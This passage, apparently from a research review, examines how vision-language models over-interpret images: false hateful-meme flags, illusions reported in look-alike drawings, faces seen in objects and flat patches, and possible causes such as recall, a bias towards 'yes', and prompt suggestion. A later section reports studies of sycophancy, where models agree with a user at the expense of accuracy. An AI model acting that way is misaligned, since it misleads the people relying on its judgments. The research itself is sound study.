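A false report of hate can lead a platform to remove an innocent post. The Hateful Memes Challenge, a 2020 competition, tested for such false reports. Its 10,000 memes include some that are hateful only because of how the words and picture combine, along with harmless near-copies that change just the words or just the picture. A model that reacts to either part alone will label these near-copies hateful.

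*Beyond Accuracy* (Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested four older models on 250 hateful and 250 harmless memes from this collection. The rates below are calculated from its published scores.

| Model | Hateful memes flagged | Harmless memes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 38% | 34% |
| Qwen2-7B | 34% | 14% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51% | 23% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, after three examples | 46% | 33% |

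The models saw no labelled examples before classifying the memes, except for Claude 3 Haiku, whose scores without examples contradict one another. LLaVA-7B flagged harmless memes almost as often as hateful ones, so its flags did little to tell them apart. All four models missed about half or more of the hateful memes, so under-interpretation is at least as large a problem here as over-interpretation.

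The prompt may have encouraged this, because the sample answer it included to show the required format was "non-hateful". The published rates also combine the near-copies with ordinary harmless memes, so they do not show whether the near-copies caused more false alarms.

In a false alarm that closely resembles the false puns, LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku both classified a harmless meme containing the word "Jewish" as hateful. LLaVA-7B's explanation was that the text was derogatory about a person's religion, and Claude 3 Haiku's was that it used offensive stereotypes. Chowdhury and colleagues found neither in the meme and concluded that the word alone had triggered both answers.

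A correct verdict can also rest on invented evidence. LLaVA-7B correctly flagged a misogynistic meme but based its explanation on a phrase that did not appear in the image, an error that a count of false positives would miss.

False alarms can be much more common outside English. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, tested models including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick on memes in six languages. On Arabic memes, GPT-4o mini's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for hateful and harmless memes, was 0.655 with an English prompt and 0.316 with an Arabic one.

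The lower score implies a high rate of false alarms. In the Arabic collection, 87% of the memes are harmless. A program that called all of them harmless would have an F1 of 0.93 for harmless memes and 0 for hateful ones, an average of 0.465. If the test kept these proportions, GPT-4o mini would have had to flag at least 47% of the harmless memes as hateful to score as low as 0.316, and more than that if it caught any hateful ones.

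Llama 4 Maverick may have gone further on German memes. With an English prompt and no examples, it scored 0.367. The German collection has 104 hateful and 75 harmless memes, and a program that called every one of them hateful would score

½ × [2 × 104 / (2 × 104 + 75) + 0] = 0.367

Other combinations of errors could produce the same score, but two other models also scored exactly 0.367 on these memes under some prompts, so the most likely explanation is that the model gave every meme the same answer. With one example of each label, Llama 4 Maverick's score rose to 0.725. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

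Wang and colleagues read GPT-4o mini's answers and found that it often flagged slang or aggressive words in harmless or sarcastic memes when prompted in the memes' own language. English prompts produced fewer such errors. Translating the memes' captions did not solve the problem, because it generally lowered the models' scores.

Translation can contribute to a false report of hate speech, as it did with one Arabic meme that jokes about a couple's quarrel. The caption is an exaggerated complaint, roughly "you've put me off dating". Google Translate rendered it as "You made me hate girls", and the model classified the meme as hate speech. The translation was partly to blame because it put the word "hate" next to a group of people before the model saw the caption. But the picture of the quarrel was unchanged and still showed what the complaint was about.

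## Do models see illusions and human faces where there are none?

Visual illusions allow a cleaner test of over-interpretation than memes do, because people can disagree about whether a meme is hateful but can measure whether two lines are the same length. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal discs look different in size because one sits among large circles and the other among small ones. Suppose someone redraws the figure so that one disc really is much bigger. The new picture still resembles the illusion, but the difference people see is real. A model that answers "they only look different" has reported an illusion that is not there.

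The cue for an illusion is a difference between how a picture looks and how it is, and the forced association is the link to a well-known figure that has such a difference. Faces in everyday objects are similar. People can see a face in an electrical socket, an experience psychologists call face pareidolia, without concluding that the socket is a person. In both cases the picture resembles something familiar, the question suggests an answer, and a model can fill in the missing details from its training.

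### Look-alikes of famous illusions

*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) paired each of ten well-known illusions with a look-alike that contained no illusion. The Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, makes two equal lines look unequal by adding arrowheads to their ends. Its look-alike also has arrowheads, but one line really is far longer. For the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit, the look-alike is an ordinary duck. Nearly every illusion also had a simpler control picture to check that a model could answer the basic question.

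The questions were simple, such as "Which is longer, the blue line or the red line?" An answer scored 1 if it matched what a person would be expected to say, and 0 otherwise. For a real illusion, a model could score 1 either by reporting the illusory appearance or by explaining the illusion. For look-alikes and controls, it had to report what was actually in the image. Ullman scored the answers alone and did not test people.

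GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, the leading models of the eight in the study, handled the real illusions well but also treated most of the look-alikes as illusions. When the prompt began with "In the following visual illusion", they treated nearly all the look-alikes this way. They also called some of the controls illusions, although Ullman had not designed these to resemble anything famous. The other five models, including LLaVA-1.5, changed their answers little when the prompt mentioned an illusion, but they answered poorly on all three kinds of picture, so their consistency is not evidence that they analyzed the pictures carefully.

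The added phrase was false for the look-alikes, so a model that accepted it was partly following a wrong premise. Models did the same when a question wrongly assumed that a magazine was in the photograph. The first result does not have this problem, because the original questions did not mention illusions. The study shows that the error exists, but ten look-alikes are too few to show how common it is.

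Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, repeated the idea with 14 illusions and 52 people. They asked what each picture is actually like and how it appears. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 21 of 28 real illusions. On the look-alikes of those 21, it got both right only three times. In 17 cases it correctly said, for example, that the left disc appeared bigger, but wrongly said that the discs were actually the same size. Claude 3.5 got both answers right for 17 real illusions and for none of their look-alikes. The most common answer among the people was correct for every look-alike they saw.

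Shinozaki and colleagues also removed the surrounding circles and similar elements from the look-alikes, leaving only the shapes to compare. GPT-4o then got both answers right for 11 of its 21 pictures, so the resemblance to an illusion seems to explain many of its errors. Claude 3.5 got both right for only two of its 17. Its errors may come from a general tendency to call two shapes the same, which would produce the wrong answer whether or not the model recognised an illusion.

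*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) used a larger set of 396 pictures based on six illusions. Half were originals, and half were modified to reverse the correct answer to the same yes/no question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Original illusions | Modified versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.2 | 5.1 |
| o3 | 91.7 | 9.1 |
| o4-mini | 90.4 | 12.1 |
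| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 | 26.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 42.7 | 65.9 |

GPT-4.1 gave the textbook answer almost every time, whatever the picture showed. This bias is visible in its separate scores for the two halves of the test, but not in the average, which was about 50% for every model and looks like guessing. Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaned the other way, so the bias towards the textbook answer is common but not universal.

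Some models from 2026 still have this bias. In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, Wang and Wang (2026) report that, without image tools, Gemini Flash models were nearly perfect on original illusions and well below chance on modified ones. They then let the models draw on the pictures. To check whether a line was straight, a model would draw a straight reference line next to it, usually in the right place. The model often answered that the line in the picture was straight even when it visibly curved away from the reference line.

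In *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited pictures of original illusions and modified versions of them to weaken the illusions before showing them to Claude Opus 4.6. The model then correctly answered 98.6% of the questions about the originals but 82.4% of those about the modified versions. The prompts may explain part of the remaining gap. For the Müller-Lyer figure, the researchers told the model to answer "not equal" only if the difference was "truly dramatic", which favours the correct answer for the original.

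### New drawings and eight wordings

Famous illusions appear many times in training data, usually with their explanations. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, therefore made 300 new drawings of 25 illusions, with varied colours, sizes and layouts. Each illusion has four drawings in each of three conditions. The normal drawings contain the illusion. The reversed drawings swap the misleading elements, so that in a Müller-Lyer figure the other line looks longer. The controls omit or rearrange those elements so that the illusion should disappear.

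In October 2026, Watanabe tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without a thinking mode in which the model can reason before it answers. The questions came in eight wordings:

| Wording | Example for two equal lines |
|---|---|
| False fact | The bottom line is slightly longer. Even so, which looks longer? |
| Neutral | Which line looks longer? |
| Warning | The same question, with advice not to trust appearances |
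| Physical fact | Which line is actually longer? |
| Illusion | The same question as the neutral one, after stating that this is an illusion |
| Kind | The same, after stating that it is an illusion of length |
| Name | The same, after naming the illusion |
| Truth | The lines are the same length. Even so, which looks longer? |

Each wording had three paraphrases, and Watanabe ran every paraphrase 16 times in each model setting. That makes 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 = 115,200 answers per setting, or 460,800 for the four settings.

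When asked for the physical fact, the models rarely gave the illusion answer. Haiku did so in 13% of calls without thinking and 3% with thinking, and Sonnet in less than 1% either way. This seems to contradict the earlier studies, but the two lines in a real Müller-Lyer figure are equal, so a model that has only memorized the usual explanation will also answer correctly.

Watanabe also checked whether the models could see real differences. In some controls, one line, disc or patch was 10% larger or lighter than the other. Haiku without thinking chose the correct side in 77% of calls, and the other three settings did so in at least 99%. But these pictures lacked the arrowheads or surrounding circles that make a figure look like an illusion. Ullman's look-alikes combined those elements with a real difference, and there appear to be no published results for Claude 5.5 models on such pictures.

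The illusion answers returned when the question was about how a picture looked. Even after the prompt had stated the truth, they appeared in 71% to 89% of calls across the four settings. These answers are not errors in themselves, because people still see one line as longer after measuring both. It is hard to tell whether the answer depends on the drawing or only on recognising a famous figure.

### Separating the drawing from the famous figure

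Watanabe used two measures for this. The first applies to 13 illusions that ask the model to choose a side, such as the longer of two lines:

D = n_ill / (n_ill + n_other)

Here n_ill is the number of answers that name the side favoured by the illusion, and n_other is the number that name the opposite side. Answers of "same" do not count. The calculation pools the normal and reversed drawings, in which the illusion favours opposite sides, so a model that always answers "top" gets a D of 0.5. A D of 1 means that whenever the model named a side, it named the one favoured by the illusion.

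Sonnet with thinking averaged a D of 0.81 with the neutral wording and 0.85 when the prompt first stated the truth. On the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus figures, it scored 1.00 with both prompts. Haiku without thinking averaged close to 0.5. Sonnet's answers must therefore depend on the drawing, at least for some illusions. However, Sonnet could be applying a remembered rule to each new drawing, such as that outward-pointing fins make a line look longer. Watanabe concedes that the data cannot distinguish this from a human-like effect on perception.

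The other 12 illusions have a yes/no question, such as whether the lines look parallel or whether a triangle is visible. For these, the measure subtracts the rate on the controls:

Δ = p(illusion answer | normal or reversed) − p(illusion answer | control)

A model that recognises the general shape of a figure and gives its usual answer will also do so on the controls, so Δ will be close to 0. The table shows both parts of Δ for six figures with the neutral wording. The control rates are averages over the four settings.

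| Figure | Illusion answer on controls | Δ for Sonnet with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Hering (straight lines look bowed) | 0% | 0.93 |
| Zöllner (parallel lines look tilted) | 13% | 0.83 |
| Kanizsa (a triangle that nobody drew) | 94% | −0.45 |
| Pinna-Brelstaff (rings seem to move) | 98% | 0.00 |
| Fraser (circles look like a spiral) | 99% | 0.00 |
| Ouchi (part of a pattern seems to shift) | 100% | 0.00 |

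The Kanizsa figure consists of notched discs whose openings suggest the corners of a triangle. In the controls the notches faced outwards and no longer outlined a triangle, yet the models reported one in 90–100% of calls. Sonnet reported a triangle more often for the controls than for the real illusion, which explains the negative Δ. The Ouchi pattern seems to move because its two parts have different orientations. Without that difference it should look still, but the models almost always said it moved or shimmered.

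Current models over-interpreted images in response to questions that did not mention an illusion. In a check before the main experiment, the summaries of the models' thinking included the illusion's name and typical answer before the models' own answers. Counting only illusion answers would have made Sonnet's response to the Ouchi pattern look as human as its response to the Hering figure.

A model's answer can also depend on both recognising the illusion and what is drawn. In the rotating snakes illusion, a still pattern of coloured rings seems to turn because of the order of its light and dark parts. In 92–100% of calls, the models reported that the control pattern rotated, although people do not see it move. But on the real illusions, Sonnet with thinking nearly always gave the direction that the drawing predicted (D = 0.99), while Haiku kept to one direction regardless of the drawing.

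Watanabe did not test people on the new drawings, so the claim that the controls look still, or show no triangle, rests on earlier research. A few controls may produce a weak illusion, but only a strong one would justify rates near 100%. The study also covers only two models from one developer, and it restricted them to one-word answers, so they could not reply, for example, "this resembles the Kanizsa figure, but there is no triangle".

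### What a hint in the question does

In Ullman's study, naming an illusion led the best models to call nearly every look-alike an illusion. In Watanabe's, telling the models that a picture was an illusion, or which illusion it was, did not reduce the number of illusion answers. These results are compatible because most of Watanabe's pictures really were illusions, so the hint was correct for them.

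A false statement in the prompt could still change an answer when little in the drawing pointed the other way. When the prompt claimed that one side of a control picture was slightly larger, Sonnet named that side in 84% of the answers that named a side. On the real illusions, where the false claim always contradicted the misleading elements, most answers that named a side contradicted the claim. On the controls, Haiku without thinking more often named the side that the prompt had not mentioned. Watanabe suggests that it read the words "even so" as signaling a contrast.

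A name inside the picture can also help mislead a model. Vo and colleagues asked models to count parts of familiar things that had been altered, such as the stripes in an Adidas logo with four stripes instead of three. When they added the subject's name to the image, accuracy fell by a further two to six percentage points. The name correctly identified the familiar subject, but it made models more likely to answer with the usual number.

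### Human faces in sockets and wood grain

Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, applied the same kind of controls to faces. They used FacesInThings, a collection that *Seeing Faces in Things* (2024) introduced of photographs of objects in which people see faces. Annotators had marked each face and recorded what kind of being it resembled. They judged 1,114 of 4,522 labelled regions to be human-like and the other 3,408 to be animals, cartoon characters, aliens or something else.

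The models had to put each region into one of five categories: human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. In the main version of the prompt, "human" meant "a human face" and "other" meant "none of the above". For 400 of the regions that people had not read as human-like, the researchers also made three controls from the same photograph:

- a background crop, taken from a part of the picture without a marked face
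- a scrambled version, which cut the region into an 8 × 8 grid and shuffled the tiles
- a flat patch in the region's average colour

If a model answers "human" because of the face-like arrangement, it should do so less often on all three controls. The researchers measured this by subtraction, much as Watanabe did:

Δ_c = p(human | region) − p(human | control c)

The table gives the percentage of "human" answers. The first three models write their answers, while the two versions of CLIP choose the category whose description best matches the image.

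| Model | Face-like region | Background | Scrambled | Flat colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 59.0 | 12.2 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 51.2 | 51.5 | 59.0 | 100 |
| SmolVLM | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 18.8 | 28.2 | 86.0 | 31.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 43.8 | 50.5 | 86.8 | 86.8 |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL gave similar results on the face-like regions but differed on the controls. LLaVA-1.5's "human" answers fell to 25% when the researchers scrambled the region and to zero when they removed all structure, so its answers depended on the arrangement. Qwen2-VL answered "human" as often for empty background as for the face-like regions, and it gave that answer for every flat patch.

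LLaVA-1.5's answers about faces are harder to call wrong than answers about a flat grey square, which is unambiguous. The boundary between a human-like face and a cartoon face is unclear, and the prompt told the model to choose the single best category if it was uncertain.

The forced choice was not the only reason for Qwen2-VL's answers. When the researchers asked for a short description of each of 20 flat patches, it described a person every time, for instance "a person standing in a room with a white wall and a window". LLaVA-1.5 described walls, and SmolVLM described a solid colour. Qwen2-VL gave the same description of a person when it was given no image, so its response to flat patches is much like the mirage effect.

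These models are small and old. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and has 7 billion parameters, while Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM have about 2 billion each, and all of them ran on a laptop. Newer models may do much better on the same test. Size alone does not explain the results, though, because SmolVLM almost never called an object human but recognised 93% of real faces.

### Rewording the categories

Chen and colleagues then used the same pictures and changed only the descriptions of the categories. One prompt gave only the five category names. The main version described them as kinds of face. A third added that the picture "may contain a face-like pattern" and widened "human" to include a "human-like face pattern". Each cell below gives the percentage of "human" answers for face-like regions, then for flat patches.

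| Category descriptions | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | 11.0 / 12.0 | 8.8 / 0.0 |
| Kinds of face | 59.0 / 0.0 | 51.2 / 100 |
| Face-like patterns | 96.2 / 100 | 80.5 / 100 |

When the prompt gave only the category names, Qwen2-VL never called a flat patch human, and LLaVA-1.5 did so about as often as it called a face-like region human. When the prompt described the categories as kinds of face, LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" only for pictures with some structure, while Qwen2-VL gave that answer for every flat patch. With the third description, LLaVA-1.5 called nearly everything human, so it again showed no preference for pictures with structure.

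A wider definition of "human" can justify more "human" answers for a socket that resembles a face, but not for a patch of plain colour. The wider definition therefore doesn't fully explain the change in LLaVA-1.5's answers. The prompt also affects how readily the model answers "human".

Describing the categories as kinds of face changed Qwen2-VL's default answer when there was no image, which helps to explain its reversal. With only the category names, it chose whichever category was listed last, but with the descriptions it chose "human" whether that was listed first or last.

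CLIP's errors came partly from the descriptions it had to choose from. It always picks the closest one, and hardly any picture resembles the words "none of the above", so it labeled scrambled sockets and flat patches as one of the faces, often the human one. The researchers next used four descriptions for each category, including concrete ones for "other", such as "a texture or pattern that is not a face". Both versions of CLIP then stopped labeling flat patches as human, and the rate at which they labeled scrambled regions as human fell from about 86% to between 20% and 22%. For the first time, both chose the human label more often for face-like regions than for any control.

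### Seeing a face and knowing that nobody is there

Someone who sees a smile in a piece of wood can say that it looks like a cat or a cartoon while knowing that it is wood. The models had to express both judgements in one word. The annotators of FacesInThings recorded only the resemblance, so their labels do not show that they believed an animal or a person was present. They also did not judge the scrambled or flat controls, so there is no human score to compare with Qwen2-VL's 100%.

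Programs built only to find faces tend to miss resemblances to a face that a person would notice, although they are right that no real face is present. RetinaFace, one such detector, found a face in about 1% of the regions. *Seeing Faces in Things* reports that further training on animal faces closes roughly half of the gap between detectors and people on pictures with these resemblances.

Expectation can mislead people too. In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which researchers led people to expect faces or letters and then showed them pure visual noise. The participants reported seeing faces or letters in about a third of the images. Noise contains random light and dark spots that can resemble an eye or a mouth, but a flat patch has none.

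## Why do models report links that are not there?

No published experiment appears to isolate what causes a model to report a pun that is not there. Researchers have tested possible causes mostly on related errors, such as wrong answers about illusions, sarcasm or the material of an object. The results point to different causes in different models, and one model can have several at once.

### Recall of familiar patterns

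A model that has read "soul mate" many times may supply "soul" whenever a caption resembles the phrase. Illusions test this kind of recall more cleanly, because researchers can reverse the correct answer while keeping a famous illusion recognisable, as Ullman did with look-alike images.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, did this on a larger scale with VI-Probe, a test based on 27 classic illusions. In the Ebbinghaus figure, for example, they changed the two equal discs by ten graded amounts so that they really differed, and made control pictures without the surrounding circles. They asked each model in separate questions whether the discs were the same and whether they were different, and gave credit only if both answers were right.

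The researchers then compared how much accuracy changed on the illusions and on the controls:

R = |A_orig − A_changed| / (|B_orig − B_changed| + 0.001)

A is the accuracy on the illusions, B is the accuracy on the matching controls, and the 0.001 prevents division by zero. An R above 1 means that changing the discs affected accuracy more when the familiar illusion was present. The table gives accuracy in percent, before and after the change.

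| Model | Illusions | Controls | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 → 4.5 | 96.6 → 52.2 | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5 → 20.9 | 92.1 → 50.2 | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 → 27.6 | 89.0 → 49.2 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.9 → 15.6 | 89.3 → 24.2 | 0.96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 → 50.7 | 83.8 → 61.6 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4 → 14.1 | 74.5 → 10.7 | 0.13 |

GPT-5's accuracy fell by 87 points on the illusions and by 44 on the controls, so its R is almost 2. The familiar figure made it harder for GPT-5 to report a real difference. But GPT-5 also missed the difference in nearly half of the controls, which contained no illusion to recall, so it may have a more general tendency to call two shapes the same.

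Claude Opus 4.1 lost about 40 points on both kinds of picture. Sun and colleagues interpret this as competition between perception and memory, partly because Claude's accuracy on the changed illusions varied with the size of the change, while GPT-5's stayed between 0 and 5%. The seven Qwen models detected the difference in only 11–30% of the changed controls. The researchers attribute this to weak visual processing, since the models did badly even without an illusion. A strong preference for answering "same" would also produce similar numbers for the larger Qwen models.

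A low R can mean several things. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored so poorly on the original illusions that its accuracy could not fall much. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better after the change, but the formula does not distinguish gains from losses. R is therefore useful only alongside the four accuracies used to calculate it.

Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare the shapes carefully. On illusions of size, this raised GPT-5's accuracy on the changed pictures by 64 percentage points but lowered its accuracy on the originals by 84, so it got at most 16% of the originals right. The researchers conclude that the instruction suppressed memory and revealed a visual ability, but a model that had merely switched its usual answer from "same" to "different" would show the same pattern.

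The evidence of recall is less direct for puns. Some false explanations complete a familiar idiom, and text-only models are more easily misled by sentences with a common joke pattern. A test closer to VI-Probe would compare non-puns based on well-known idioms with equally playful non-puns based on unfamiliar sentences.

### A preference for "yes"

A model might also report a pun because the question mentions one. MultiPun's two prompt wordings help test this. The table, taken from Xu and colleagues' results, shows the percentage of homophonic items that models classified as puns under each prompt.

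| Model | Real puns, "pun" prompt | Real puns, "non-pun" prompt | Non-puns, "pun" prompt | Non-puns, "non-pun" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-13B | 96.9 | 4.6 | 97.7 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 99.0 | 77.9 | 94.6 | 35.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91.2 | 76.3 | 57.7 | 19.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4 | 96.9 | 86.6 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.9 | 96.4 | 73.2 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 93.3 | 66.8 | 52.4 |

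The prompt's wording almost completely determined LLaVA's answers. It had no effect on how many real puns GPT-4o accepted, and GPT-4o still labeled more than half of the non-puns as puns when the prompt suggested they weren't. The prompt's suggestion can explain only a small part of the false positives from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

These results could still reflect a preference for the word "true", which meant "pun" under both prompts. But GPT-4o rejected 78.6% of the same non-puns in the explanation task, which also begins with a true-or-false verdict. If it had a fixed preference for "true", it would not have improved so much.

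Models also show no general preference for "yes" on questions about text alone. Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement a question contains, a habit called acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models for this habit, using questions about legal texts in three languages. A neutral question offered two options, such as "valid" and "void", while other versions asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that a clause was valid.

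In English, all five models answered "no" to the plain yes/no question more often than they chose the second option in the neutral question. Out of 3,394 answers to each question, GPT-4o chose the second option 1,265 times and "no" 2,145 times. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish. Braun concludes that in English the models favour "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

The "disagree" version does not support this conclusion. A model that classifies a clause as valid should answer "no" when asked whether it disagrees that the clause is valid. GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times in the neutral version but answered "no" only 1,476 times here. The other four models also answered "no" less often than they had chosen the first option. Braun instead compared the "no" answers with the number of times each model had chosen the second option, which makes most of these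 results look like increases.

Every rewording in English moved the models away from the first option. They may have chosen it too often in the neutral version because it came first. The results do not show a consistent preference for either "yes" or "no".

Some vision-language models strongly favour "yes". In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) reduced this preference by changing a model's internal computation. They worked mainly with LLaVA-1.5 7B, which answered "yes" more than 90% of the time on three tests, although "yes" was correct for only about half of the questions.

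The researchers adjusted the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next step. In the last eight of the model's 32 layers, they moved the attention given to tokens before the image, such as the general instructions, to the image and the question, in proportion to what each already received. The model then said "yes" less often, and it got more than twice as many pairs right on a test with captions that differ only in word order.

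Giving all of this attention to the question worked better than giving it all to the image, so neglect of the image was not the whole problem. The experiment shows that a preference for "yes" can have an internal cause that researchers can change, although the model is from 2023 and none of the tests involved puns.

### Agreeing with the user

Xu and colleagues attribute the effect of prompt wording on MultiPun results to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. They attribute sycophancy in turn to alignment, the later training that makes a model more helpful and better behaved. They did not compare models before and after that training, so this is a hypothesis. Their prompts did not state a user's opinion, so they tested a weaker kind of suggestion than most studies of sycophancy do.

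*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) identifies a mechanism for agreement with stated opinions in text-only models. A few attention heads, small units that move information between tokens, carry the user's opinion early in the network, and this biases the later retrieval of an answer. Disabling these heads substantially reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact. The models' responses to questions such as "Are you sure?", which express doubt without giving an opinion, relied on different heads.

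Sycophancy may therefore have several mechanisms even within one model. A similar experiment on MultiPun could test whether disabling the heads that carry the word "pun" from the question reduces false positives. If the model still accepted the banana cartoons as puns, something other than those heads would have to be causing the error.

### Information that does not reach the answer

A model may contain the information needed for a correct answer and still answer wrongly, as Qwen2.5-VL-7B did on PragMatch, the sarcasm test by Mukhametsharip and colleagues. The table compares AUROC with paired accuracy, both in percent, for sarcastic and mismatched captions.

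| Model | AUROC | Paired accuracy | Paired accuracy without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.0 | 13.4 | 55.3 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 85.5 | 50.6 | 71.6 |
| Idefics2-8B | 82.5 | 10.2 | 2.6 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 66.9 | 7.4 | 47.1 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B mainly had a threshold problem. InternVL2.5-8B's scores separated the captions much less well, so a better threshold would help it less.

Even a high AUROC does not show that a model understood how the image and caption relate. The sarcastic captions differ in style from the others, and three of the four models did better without the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores may therefore partly reflect the style of the Twitter posts. Removing the image did not help on the other two data sets tested.

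A model can also give literal captions higher sarcasm scores than sarcastic ones. Idefics2-8B usually did this, with an AUROC of only 14.2% for sarcastic against literal captions. A low threshold therefore does not fully explain its false reports of sarcasm in plain descriptions, because raising the threshold would remove sarcastic captions before most of the literal ones.

*Represented but misread* examined this gap in six open models, comparing each one before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models had to decide whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal states, separated the two kinds of text well, with a median d′ ranging from 1.35 for short chat messages to 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' own answers were much worse, and many had a negative d′, meaning that human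 texts tended to get higher "AI" scores than AI-written texts did.

Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by 0.34 on average, though the effect depended on the model and the prompt. But it improved judgments about negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Several models judged these poorly before post-training and well afterwards, although the probes identified the true statements nearly perfectly both before and after.

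A successful probe does not prove that a model has a usable concept of AI authorship. On the chat messages, a classifier based only on word frequencies did slightly better than the typical probe, with a d′ of 1.73. A probe trained to detect puns would have the same problem, because it might learn the style of MultiPun's captions. To rule this out, researchers could test the probe on the same caption paired with different pictures.

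### Language habits or misleading pictures

Many methods for reducing hallucination assume that expectations learned from text override what the image shows. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption on yes/no questions about the colours, materials and states of objects. They calculated two differences between a model's raw scores, or logits, for "yes" and "no":

δ_vis = logit(yes | image, question) − logit(no | image, question)

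δ_prior = logit(yes | grey image, question) − logit(no | grey image, question)

The plain grey image contains no relevant information, so δ_prior estimates which answer the model tends to give from the question alone. Three small models answered a total of 10,791 questions whose correct answer was "no". Their errors correlated at 0.76 to 0.84 with δ_vis but only 0.07 to 0.18 with δ_prior.

The high correlations are less informative than they seem. A model answers "yes" when the logit for "yes" is higher, so a positive δ_vis is another description of the wrong answer. δ_vis also includes any influence of language habits, because the model still reads the question. The low correlations are more useful because they show that the answer to a grey image poorly predicts the errors on real pictures.

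Colours that the models favoured with a grey image tended to produce more false positives, but favoured materials did not. Subtracting a multiple of δ_prior from δ_vis lowered the false-positive rate for colour by 12 to 17 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues describe this as correcting a badly placed threshold, but the correction depends on the model's preference without a real image, so language habits may still contribute to errors about colour.

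The same correction did not help two of the three models on questions about materials. Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrongly answered "yes" to 44% of the questions about rubber and 42% of those about paper, and its grey-image score did not favour "yes" for these materials. Yet a classifier trained on the model's internal states at layer 28 of 36 made fewer false positives across the material questions than the model itself. Some of the correct information was present at that layer but did not reach the answer.

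The balance between expectation and image also matters when a picture is unusual. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, used pictures such as a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder, where a model might expect a parrot. For 11 open models, they estimated how two factors affected the chance that the answer followed the image:

log-odds(answer follows image) = a log τ − bπ + k

Here τ is the clarity of the image, π is the strength of the model's expectation when it sees no image, and k is a constant. The weights a and b were both clearly positive for ten of the models. These models were therefore more likely to report the parrot when the picture was blurred or their expectation was stronger. But together the two factors explained only 3–10% of the variation in new cases, so they predict any single answer poorly.

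The researchers traced the image's influence to a small set of attention heads, which the models also used when the picture contained nothing unexpected. In the nine models tested, strengthening these heads corrected only 12–33% of the answers that did not reflect the image. Sharpening the unexpected object did not help, so poor visibility does not seem to cause the errors on clear pictures.

To reject a false pun, the model has to notice that a relation is missing. No object in the drawing of two bananas contradicts the claim that "banana" sounds like "soul", whereas in the parrot error the eagle contradicts the answer "parrot". The study's results on *NaturalBench* may be closer to the false pun, because three LLaVA models often had a default "yes" or "no" instead of an expectation about an object. Changing the object the question asked about then affected their answers about as much as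 changing the rest of the picture.

A vision-language model's answer can follow the text even when the model gives more weight to visual evidence, because the text may provide stronger evidence. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) shows this with a two-parameter model that separates the strength of the evidence in each input from the vision-language model's bias towards that input. Similarly, "You are my banana mate" may suggest "soul mate" so strongly that a neutral drawing has little effect.

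### Does training discourage "there is nothing here"?

Models may learn to report links because their training rarely rewards them for reporting none. People who write questions about a cartoon usually ask about something that is in it, and raters may prefer an interesting explanation to a plain "no". This is plausible, but the studies of puns, sarcasm and illusions discussed here did not measure how often training data contain questions whose correct answer is that there is no link.

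Signal detection theory shows how an imbalance of this kind could affect the threshold. If p is the share of puns that a model should expect and both kinds of error are equally costly, the threshold that gives the fewest errors is

c = −(1/d′) × ln[p / (1 − p)]

On MultiPun's homophonic items, GPT-5.1 had a sensitivity (d′) of 1.19 and a threshold (c) of −0.90 in the detection task. This threshold would be optimal if about three-quarters of the items were puns, but only one-third are. It would also be optimal for equal numbers of puns and non-puns if missing a pun were about three times as bad as reporting one that wasn't there. A moderate imbalance in training data or rewards could produce this threshold, but the calculation does not show that GPT-5.1 learned from one.

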